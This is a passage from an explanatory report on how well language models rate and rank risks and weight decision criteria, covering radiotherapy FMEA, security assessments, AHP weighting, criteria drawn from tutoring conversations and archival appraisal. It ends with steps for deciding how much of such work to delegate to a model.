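Some of the gap between the models and the experts, but not all of it, comes from how the team built the list. When two models suggested the same failure with different RPNs, the team kept the version with the higher RPN to avoid underestimating a risk, which raised the models' average. The RPNs of the 79 versions the team kept add up to about 8,700. Even if all 67 discarded duplicates had scored close to zero, the average of all 146 would have been about 60, compared with the experts' 36.

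Removing the failures that experts had already listed probably widened the gap too. The earlier teams had probably found most of the failures that experts consider serious, so the ones left for the models to suggest would be those that experts consider minor. The models were also rating their own suggestions. Any judge's list will tend to look less important to a different judge, and the models might have given low ratings to failures that only the experts had thought of. A fairer test would have both sides rate a list with equal numbers of failures from each.

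Whether a failure counted as new also depended partly on how failures were defined. The earlier analysis had included failure to perform necessary physics checks, with too much trust in the automated plan listed as the cause. Nair and colleagues counted skipped quality checks as new because the cause was confusion about whose job it was to do them.

The experts' ratings could also be too low. Several members of the team had helped develop the models behind such software as well as treating patients. They would have known more than a language model about the program's safeguards, but they might also have trusted the program more. No second team rated the 79 failures, so the study can't show how much two groups of experts would have disagreed. The two English hospital teams that analysed the same drug process differed widely.

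In computer security, models rated risks lower than professionals did. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, wrote answers a supplier might give to 18 questions about its computer security. They asked 50 technology and security professionals and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The professionals' ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' averaged 1.94, and the models' average was lower on every question.

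The difference was mainly in the overall level of the ratings, since the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.81. When the questions are ranked by those averages, the correlation is lower, at about 0.67, and the largest disagreement is over hardware. The supplier said its inventory covered about 98% of its equipment. The professionals ranked this joint sixth among the 18 risks, but the models ranked it second from last. Pinto and colleagues report that the professionals were more concerned about incomplete coverage. The professionals may have been thinking that nobody can protect a machine that isn't in the inventory, a point the supplier's answer does not mention.

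The professionals also disagreed among themselves. Their individual ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.44, larger than the 1.66 gap between their average and the models'. Senior staff and specialists gave an average rating of 3.87, and everyone else averaged 3.12. The models' average was closer to that of the less experienced group, but their ratings correlated more strongly with the senior group's (0.82) than with the less experienced group's (0.60). The less experienced group had only 18 members, so its averages are noisier, which would lower its correlation with any other ratings.

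The wording of the items may explain why models rated risk too high in one study and too low in the other. Pinto and colleagues made the supplier's answers mostly positive because real suppliers tend to describe themselves that way. A model may give such answers more weight than an experienced assessor would. In the radiotherapy study, the models had to consider what could go wrong. A tester could check this explanation by having models rate the same weakness described once in a supplier's words and once in an inspector's.

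Human experts sometimes give high scores too. In Faught, Klages and colleagues' *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, six medical physicists considered what could go wrong if their group used a language model for advice on policies and guidelines. They listed 22 failures and gave 14 of them an RPN of at least 125. A model with access to 32 professional reports, including the one that sets out the rating method, listed ten failures, six of which matched the physicists'. For those six, the model's RPNs differed from the physicists' by 0 to 144 but were always on the same side of 125. This agreement is weak evidence, because the model rated nine of its ten failures above 125. At least five of the six shared failures were therefore above it on both lists.

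A clearer case of overrating comes from *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), in which language models judged how serious the mistakes in other models' answers were. In a small human check, the judges flagged 11 of 100 answers at one severity threshold, about five times as many as the two flagged by a human expert. The researchers argue that this left their ranking of the models intact because the overrating was not limited to particular models' mistakes. However, the rate of overrating ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the model.

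These results don't support a general rule that models exaggerate risk. A hospital or company that wanted to correct its model's scores would have to measure the gap on the kinds of items it rates.

### How higher ratings can change the order

The models' ranking in the radiotherapy study would still have been useful if their only error had been to score everything too high. Nair and colleagues compared the models' RPNs with the experts' using the concordance index, the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order. The index is 1 for identical rankings and 0.5 for rankings that agree only by chance, and here it was 0.53. Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement, but with 79 failures, two unrelated rankings would score at least that high about one time in five. Even the two English hospital teams' rankings would have scored a little over 0.6.

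Multiplying the ratings can turn a level difference into an order difference even when only one rating is too high. Suppose a model agrees with the experts about everything except severity, which it rates three points too high:

| Failure | Experts' S, O, D | Experts' RPN | Model's S, O, D | Model's RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 2 | 40 | 7, 5, 2 | 70 |
| B | 2, 3, 6 | 36 | 5, 3, 6 | 90 |

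The model still rates A two points more severe than B. But each extra point of severity adds O × D to the RPN, which is 10 for A and 18 for B, so three extra points add 30 to A and 54 to B, and B moves to the top. Comparing the model's severity ratings with the experts' would reveal the constant three-point gap, and subtracting three from each of the model's ratings would restore the experts' order.

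This effect is probably too small to explain the radiotherapy result. As a rough check, suppose a model had rated each of the experts' top ten failures 3.2 points higher for severity than the experts did, 2.6 points higher for detection and 0.5 points lower for occurrence. These are the average gaps in the study, and ratings are capped at 10. Only three of the 45 possible pairs would have swapped places. More pairs would have swapped among the other 69 failures, because their average RPN was only about 21. Even so, a constant shift seems unlikely to bring agreement down almost to chance.

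Combining the models' lists may have done more damage. Each participant wrote a different scoring prompt, and one gave the model the program's user manual. Suppose one participant's model gave all its failures RPNs between 100 and 200, while another's gave RPNs between 20 and 80. In the combined list, every failure from the first would rank above every failure from the second. The combined ranking could disagree badly with the experts' even if each model had put its own suggestions in the experts' order. Calculating the concordance index separately for each participant's list would show whether this happened.

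Nair and colleagues may also be right that the models disagreed with the experts about particular failures. They describe the models' scoring as often vague or inconsistent. But they did not standardise the prompts, because they wanted to find as many new failures as possible. The models did find the three failures that the experts then rated highest. The study is better evidence that models can suggest failures worth considering than that they rank failures badly.

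### Five models rank the risks of AI in lung procedures

Interventional pulmonologists carry out procedures inside the lungs and chest, such as guiding a thin tube down the airways to take a sample. They increasingly use AI to interpret images and steer instruments. For *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) asked five models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank the ten most important risks of using AI in this field. They also asked for impact and likelihood scores from 1 to 5 but did not define the scores or give examples, so the results are close to a measure of salience.

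Marchi and Corbetta sorted the 50 answers into eight kinds of risk. Every model's top two risks were either technical error, such as misreading an image or steering an instrument to the wrong place, or automation bias, in which clinicians trust the AI's output too readily. All five models listed the loss of clinicians' skills through relying on AI, but none ranked it above third, and its average position was 4.8.

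Practising specialists had seemed to see this differently. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) describes an earlier survey of 118 specialists from ten countries. In that survey, 89% agreed that loss of skill was a priority for research, the highest figure for any of the twelve topics.

Marchi and Corbetta consider this contrast one of their most important findings, but they give two reasons to interpret it cautiously. First, the models had to rank loss of skill against nine other risks, while the specialists only had to say whether they agreed with a statement about it, and it is much easier to agree that a risk matters than to rank it first. Second, the specialists train junior colleagues and have to maintain their own skills, so loss of skill affects them personally in a way it can't affect a model.

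The comparison also calls for caution because the survey was about loss of skill, so the subject was already on the specialists' minds. The survey asked about priorities for research, and a doctor might want more research on loss of skill because so little is known about it, yet still think that misdiagnosis is the greater danger to a patient. Familiarity with the terms may matter too. Only 38% of the specialists had heard of automation bias before the survey defined it, but 81% considered it clinically relevant after reading the definition. A fair comparison would require giving specialists the models' prompt and asking them for ten risks of their own.

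The models' scores were closer than their rankings suggest. They gave loss of skill an average of 3.8 for both impact and likelihood, compared with 4.33 and 3.44 for technical errors. Each model's ranking closely followed the product of its own impact and likelihood scores. That product leaves out how easily a problem can be detected, which might have mattered for loss of skill, because a clinician may not notice a fading skill until the AI is unavailable.

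Marchi and Corbetta explain the ranking by saying that models reflect what people have published. A risk that many papers discuss may come up first, even if it harms few patients. Little has been written about AI safety in lung procedures, so the models probably drew on the larger literature about AI in medicine. The five models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate opinions would be. In the earlier experiment with shrinking summaries, models from different companies also often agreed about what was important.

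The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Marchi and Corbetta describe a rapidly growing literature on loss of skill, so text on the subject was available for training the models. A direct test would count how often publications discuss each risk and check whether the counts predict the models' order better than specialists' rankings do. It would also need repeated runs, because Marchi and Corbetta kept only one full set of answers from each model and could not measure how much the order varied.

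### What the models had to go on

The amount of information given to the models varied widely between studies. For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (November 2023), Collier, Gruss and Abrahams gave ChatGPT 3.5, now mainly of historical interest, little more than the names of six products, such as "hammer" and "fire extinguisher". They asked it to list the ways each product could fail or injure someone and then fill in an FMEA table. Thirteen product safety experts provided 24 reviews of the results, covering five of the products.

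The experts thought the model was better at listing failures than at rating them. They called the list's completeness good or better in 79% of reviews, but they called the severity ratings poor or fair in 54%, the occurrence ratings in about 70% and the detection ratings in about 65%. One expert complained that the numbers seemed "too severe and too common". Another objected that a drainage fault that could flood a house got only a 5 for severity, apparently because the model counted damage to the product but not to its surroundings. The experts graded the model's numbers but didn't provide their own, so the study can't show whether the model's ratings were too high on average.

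Some of these faults would be hard to avoid when the model is given only a product's name. One expert noticed that the model had assumed people would use the product at work, where an employer can insist on protective equipment. The severity and likelihood of an injury both depend on who the users are, but the prompt didn't specify this, so the model had to assume something.

A rating scale defines what each number means, but raters still have to decide how to apply those definitions, as they did with the older engineering scales. The models in the radiotherapy study had a published scale and still rated severity about three points higher than the experts did.

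Examples scored by experts can show a model how those experts apply their scale. In *Safety Risk Analysis with Generative Large-Language Models*, Koufigar, Nguyen and colleagues used 112 descriptions of radiotherapy failures for which an expert panel had published agreed ratings. They set aside 54 as possible examples and tested GPT-5 on the other 58. With examples and two other prompting techniques, the model's RPNs had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the panel's. Without examples, its ratings were unreliable, and several prompts produced kappas close to zero or negative.

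This comparison is more informative than most because the model and the failures stayed the same while the prompt changed. The 0.66 may be slightly too high, since Koufigar and colleagues tried several prompts and highlighted the best one. The panel's ratings were also public, so GPT-5 could have seen them in training, but if it had remembered them, it should have done well without examples.

Even with the best prompt, agreement was lower for detection (weighted kappa 0.48) than for severity (0.58) or occurrence (0.64). Koufigar and colleagues think detection was hardest because it depends on how a particular institution works. A scored example from one hospital doesn't show who checks treatment plans at another.

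Engineers can supply some of this knowledge by describing how the system fits together. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, reproduce an example from the car industry's joint handbook about the motor that raises a car window. When a part holding the motor's electrical contacts bends, the motor sometimes connects the wrong coils and turns too slowly. The handbook rates the severity as 6. Someone who knew only that a small part had bent would have little basis for that rating, because the severity depends on what the bend causes.

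Younus and colleagues point out that most FMEA documents are written in ordinary language, with inconsistent terms and no link to the digital models engineers use for design. They recommend an ontology, a formal map of a system's parts, functions and failures, which software could use to follow such chains.

In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave general-purpose models engineers' existing diagrams of several vehicle systems. The models had to identify the components and the signals between them, then fill in a complete FMEA worksheet. Compared with expert-validated answers, the models were 92% accurate at identifying signals and classifying components, and 70% to 90% accurate at rating severity, occurrence and detection.

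An RPN depends on all three ratings, so an error in any one of them can make it wrong. If each rating were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right for only 51% of failures. The figure would be 34% at 70% accuracy and 73% at 90%. Accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the errors, so it can't distinguish a model that rates failures consistently too high or too low from one that ranks them in a different order.

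These results look better than those from the radiotherapy study, but the diagrams may not be the reason. The two studies used different failures and measured agreement differently. Vehicle systems are also better documented than a new radiotherapy program, so the models may have learned typical ratings for them in training. To isolate the effect of the diagrams, a tester would have to have one model rate the same failures with and without the diagrams.

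Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy found that poor diagrams made the results markedly worse, and that the models could not reliably propose new ways of detecting failures. A diagram of the invented Rivers Board's dam could show that both gates depend on one power supply, but even a good one would not show that the crew skips the monthly gate test whenever the access road is icy. The engineers might know this and rate detection accordingly, but they would have to tell the model.

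## Supplying the missing criteria

The easiest way to supply a missing criterion is to write it into the instruction. This works for criteria that experts could state but did not think to mention, and for local facts, such as the dam crew's habit of skipping the gate test when the road is icy. At Te Papa, one sentence about the provenance programme might have changed many of the model's choices. This approach fails when experts can't put a criterion into words, and models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows. A list also doesn't specify how much each criterion should count.

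### Comparing criteria two at a time

A model asked for all the weights at once must judge every criterion against every other in a single answer. The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, instead compares criteria two at a time. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) describes his scale, on which 1 means that two things matter equally, 3 that one matters slightly more, and 5 that one clearly matters more.

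*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the comparison of criteria for language models. The model only has to choose which of two criteria is more important, or neither. It sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, because the order can affect its choice. If the two answers disagree, the pair counts as a tie. Otherwise, the method gives every criterion judged more important the same fixed ratio over the other, such as 2.

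Suppose a model is weighing uniqueness, likely use and storage cost for an archivist. It puts uniqueness above the other two and likely use above storage cost:

| | Uniqueness | Likely use | Storage cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Likely use | ½ | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Storage cost | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0.20 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of this matrix, so multiplying the matrix by them scales every weight by the same factor. With three criteria, we can calculate them more simply by multiplying the entries in each row to get 4, 1 and ¼, taking the cube roots (1.59, 1 and 0.63), and scaling these to add up to 1.

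The enlargement factor shows whether the comparisons fit together. With three criteria it would be exactly 3 if they fitted perfectly, and here it is 3.05. The consistency index divides the excess by the number of criteria minus one:

(3.05 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) ≈ 0.027

Dividing the consistency index by 0.58, the average index for random comparisons of three items, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.05. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) gives the usual limit as 0.1.

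If the model had ranked storage cost above uniqueness but kept its other two answers, its preferences would have been circular. All three weights would then be one third, and the consistency ratio would be 0.43. In such cases, Yang, Pan and colleagues show the model its earlier answers and reasons and ask it to compare every pair again. They keep the new answers only if they are more consistent than the old ones.

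The weights can settle the archive's choice between the flood letters and the flood photographs. The letters scored 5 for uniqueness and 2 for likely use, and the photographs scored 3 and 5. If they cost the same to store, the letters score higher overall by 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.31, or 0.05. The photographs would score higher if the weights were equal. They would also score higher if the fixed ratio were 1.5 instead of 2, so a close decision can depend on a number the archivist never chose.

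Yang, Pan and colleagues tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers for which they already knew the better one. Each answer passed or failed a list of criteria, and the weights turned those results into a score. The table shows how often the better answer scored higher when GPT-4.1, an older model, supplied the weights:

| Kind of test | Equal weights | Weights requested directly | Weights from pairs |
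|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requests with expert-written criteria | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| Scholarly questions | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| Factual and logical correctness | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| Subtle differences in content | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Difficult chat comparisons | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| Precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

The gains over equal weights are modest, between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points. They may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the ratio and the consistency limit separately for each test, although accuracy stayed steady at every ratio they tried from 2 upwards. Accuracy on the factual test fell from 78.3% to 75.8% when the model compared all the pairs in a single request instead of in separate questions. Ten criteria require 90 questions, but an archive would need to ask them only once for each instruction, however many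 records it had.

The weights are still the model's own, and consistent weights can be wrong for a particular archive. *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI* (2024) had GPT-4 play seven experts, whose combined comparisons easily passed the consistency check. Passing shows that the answers were coherent, but it doesn't show that seven real experts would have given them. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) also used simulated experts, and acknowledges that adding a compliance auditor would probably change the weights.

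An archivist could make the comparisons herself. Comparing every pair takes only three comparisons for three criteria, but 45 for ten. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) suggests combining several experts' comparisons, but calls a regression on logged accept-or-reject decisions the most rigorous source of weights. An expert's comparisons give the weights she states, and her decisions may follow different ones.

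### Turning past decisions into written steps

Past decisions can supply criteria that experts apply but can't explain. Classifiers learn such criteria without making them explicit. Cho and colleagues tried to get a model to write them down in a form beginners could use.

The researchers had 700 conversations from maths lessons for young children. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert would have given instead. GPT-4o read 320 of these and wrote out the steps in the experts' thinking. The researchers compared the result with a guide from earlier work in which four expert tutors had explained their approach in interviews. The experts' guide has three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. The model's guide has eight, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging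 another attempt.

The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored maths and gave them different guides, or none. The final sample was 456 people, who each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared them with the experts' replies to the same mistakes:

| Guide given to novices | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
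| None | 0.84 |
| Model's guide, without conversations | 0.48 |
| Model's guide from conversations, exactly three steps | 0.46 |
| Experts' own guide | 0.43 |
| Model's guide from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide scored slightly above the experts, though the margin of error is too wide to conclude that the two groups were equally good. The novices did significantly better than all the remaining groups. The model had therefore learned something from the conversations that it did not supply from training alone, and requiring three steps removed most of the benefit.

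It is less clear that the model found a tacit criterion. Its guide beat the experts' guide on caring, but the difference in usefulness could have been due to chance. About 60% of the replies written with the best guide opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% for the guide written without conversations. The experts' guide also mentions encouragement, but only as one option in a long list. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer directions.

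The scoring raises another doubt. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and those based on the best guide scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own. A scale that rates the model's replies above the experts' can't be measuring only what the experts value. Replies based on two universities' general teaching tips also scored about as well overall as those based on the guide, although they scored 0.4 and 0.6 points lower for usefulness. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness.

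An archive could try the same method with records that its archivists had kept and discarded. The archivists could read the resulting rules and object to them, which they can't easily do with a classifier. They would need to check the rules because similar decisions can come from different reasoning, as Yuan (2026) argues in a theoretical paper, *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*. Suppose the archivist kept the flood letters because no local newspaper survived. A model that saw only her decision might write "keep letters about disasters". That rule would keep too many letters in a district whose newspaper had survived, and it would miss the only letters about an ordinary year in a district with no surviving newspaper.

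Written rules can also make an old bias seem reasonable. If past archivists kept head office files and destroyed regional ones, a model might conclude that "records of central policy have lasting value". Few archivists would object to that rule, but if they followed it, they would keep destroying regional files. Policies also change, as they did when British archivists reconsidered the value of records for family history.

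The archive can reduce this risk by leaving out decisions made under superseded rules and having current staff reappraise a sample of the rest without seeing the old outcomes. If the new decisions differ from the old ones mainly for one region or community, the old decisions are a poor source of criteria for those records. Staff can't reappraise records that earlier archivists destroyed.

### How much of a judgment fits into written criteria

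Spangher and colleagues estimated how much of people's preferences even a long list of criteria would miss. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts. People had made these judgments for their own purposes, such as choosing articles for a news site's home page. For each of 42 tasks, they tried to predict the choices first with programs that checked features such as text length, then with those programs plus written criteria, and finally with a model trained directly on the texts and choices.

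They measured each method by the probability that it would score a chosen text above an unchosen one, where 0.5 is chance. For upvotes on short stories, the three methods reached 0.609, 0.665 and 0.792. The written criteria and programs together scored 0.165 above chance, which is 57% of the trained model's 0.292. The researchers call the remaining 43% the articulability gap.

The same calculation gives these shares for other tasks, with small discrepancies from rounding:

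| Choice to predict | Programs | Added by written criteria | Trained model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors put an article on the home page | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| A US agency responds to a public comment | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Readers upvote a joke | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Readers upvote an answer about maths | 40% | 35% | 26% |
| Researchers cite a paper | 50% | 7% | 42% |
| Readers upvote a story | 37% | 19% | 43% |

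Expert selections were the easiest to put into words, and community votes were the hardest. Gaps also tended to be larger when more people made the judgment. This is mildly encouraging for appraisal and failure analysis, where small groups of professionals have to justify their decisions. The first two rows are the closest to judgments of importance, and their gaps are small. But the study included no archival or engineering records.

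Written criteria can nearly match a trained model and still miss many of the experts' choices. For home pages, the criteria ranked the chosen article higher 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the trained model. The choices both missed may reflect chance, personal taste, or facts outside the article, such as what else happened that day. A trained model can also miss a lot that could be predicted. In peer review, the trained model scored 0.777 at predicting which papers a conference accepted, while the average recommendation from half of each paper's reviewers scored 0.881.

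The measured gaps could also be too large, because a better list of criteria might close them. The researchers estimated how many criteria they had missed from how many new ones kept turning up, much as the overlap between two hospital teams' lists can be used to estimate how many failures both missed. Across 13 tasks, the average gap fell from 38% with the researchers' own criteria to 21% when they added criteria from three other search methods and allowed for undiscovered ones. No expert in any of these fields wrote criteria for the study, so an archivist's list might narrow a gap further.

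Two people examined texts that the trained model rated highly but that did not score highly under the written criteria. Many were clear, surprising or novel. These qualities are easy to name but hard to define. Novelty also depends on what else exists, as uniqueness does in archives.

The size of the gap also doesn't show how much harm it will do. For answers to maths questions, the gap was smaller when predicting which answer the questioner accepted than when predicting votes. Yet relying on written criteria lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points for accepted answers and only 1.4 for votes. Spangher and colleagues explain that a gap does more harm when the candidates are close together, as records near an archive's cut-off usually are.

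An organisation with thousands of past decisions could train its own model on them to recover some of what its written criteria miss. The model would also learn the biases in those decisions, and it wouldn't produce rules that anyone could read. A small archive may have too few decisions to train one. One of the study's tasks had only 72 comedy sketches, too few to show whether the criteria predicted anything.

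### Deciding how much to delegate

Spangher and colleagues advise measuring the gap where possible, relying on written criteria where it is small, and considering leaving a task to people when a model can't learn the rest. An archive or engineering team could apply that advice in five steps:

1. **Run a pilot on items that experts have already judged.** A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of items. At least two experts should judge each item independently. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of only 0.158 between pairs of its 16 expert raters, though nearly all the scores were high, which left little to rank.
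2. **Examine the order differences at the cut-off.** If the archive can keep 40 of the 300 records and the model's top 40 includes 34 of the experts' choices, staff should read the six it missed and the six it chose instead. If the model lacked a fact, they can add it. If it gave a criterion too much weight, they can compare the criteria themselves. If they are sure the model is wrong but can't explain why, similar records should go to a person.
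3. **Send irreversible and ambiguous cases to a person.** A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to ambiguity. It is better to rerun the ranking with slightly different weights and pick out the items that cross the cut-off, as the letters and photographs would.
4. **Check a random sample of the remaining decisions.** A model can make the same mistake every time, so stable answers are not necessarily right. The checker should judge each item before seeing the model's answer.
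5. **Repeat the pilot after every model update.** The same expert judgments will do, as long as they stay out of the prompt and any training data. Switching to a cheaper model also calls for a new pilot. In Cho and colleagues' study, guides written by the older Claude 3 Haiku did not improve its replies at all, though newer Claude models' guides did.

The model saves time only if checking its work takes less time than appraising every record by hand. Suppose an archivist takes five minutes to appraise a record, so 10,000 records would take 833 hours by hand. A pilot in which two archivists each judge 300 records would take 50 hours, and a random check of 500 decisions would take 42. If the model also sends 20% of the records to a person, that adds 167 hours. The total is 259 hours, 574 fewer than appraising every record by hand.

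If 80% of the records need a person, the total is 759 hours and the saving is only 74. The number of records at which delegation starts to save time is:

break-even = (pilot hours + checking hours) ÷ (hours per record × share left to the model)

With these figures, the pilot breaks even at about 1,400 records if the model can handle 80% of them, and at about 5,500 if it can handle 20%. Te Papa's collection was large enough, but many of its descriptions fitted several classes, so people would still have had to do a large share of the work.

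The rule about irreversible cases is harder to apply in archives. Government departments keep so few of their paper records that sending every proposed destruction to a person would leave the model almost nothing to decide. A person could instead approve destruction for whole classes of records where the schedule is clear, such as old payment vouchers, and review the rest individually. Archives could also hold rejected records for a few years before destroying them, which would give staff time to discover mistakes but require more storage.

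A model could also save time without making any final decisions. An archive could use the model's ranking to decide which boxes people open first, so that a mistake would delay the review of a valuable record rather than cause the record to be destroyed. Engineers could ask a model to suggest failures for their worksheet but not let it remove any, so that a bad rating from the model would not take a dangerous failure off the list. They would spend some time rejecting poor suggestions, as the radiotherapy team did.
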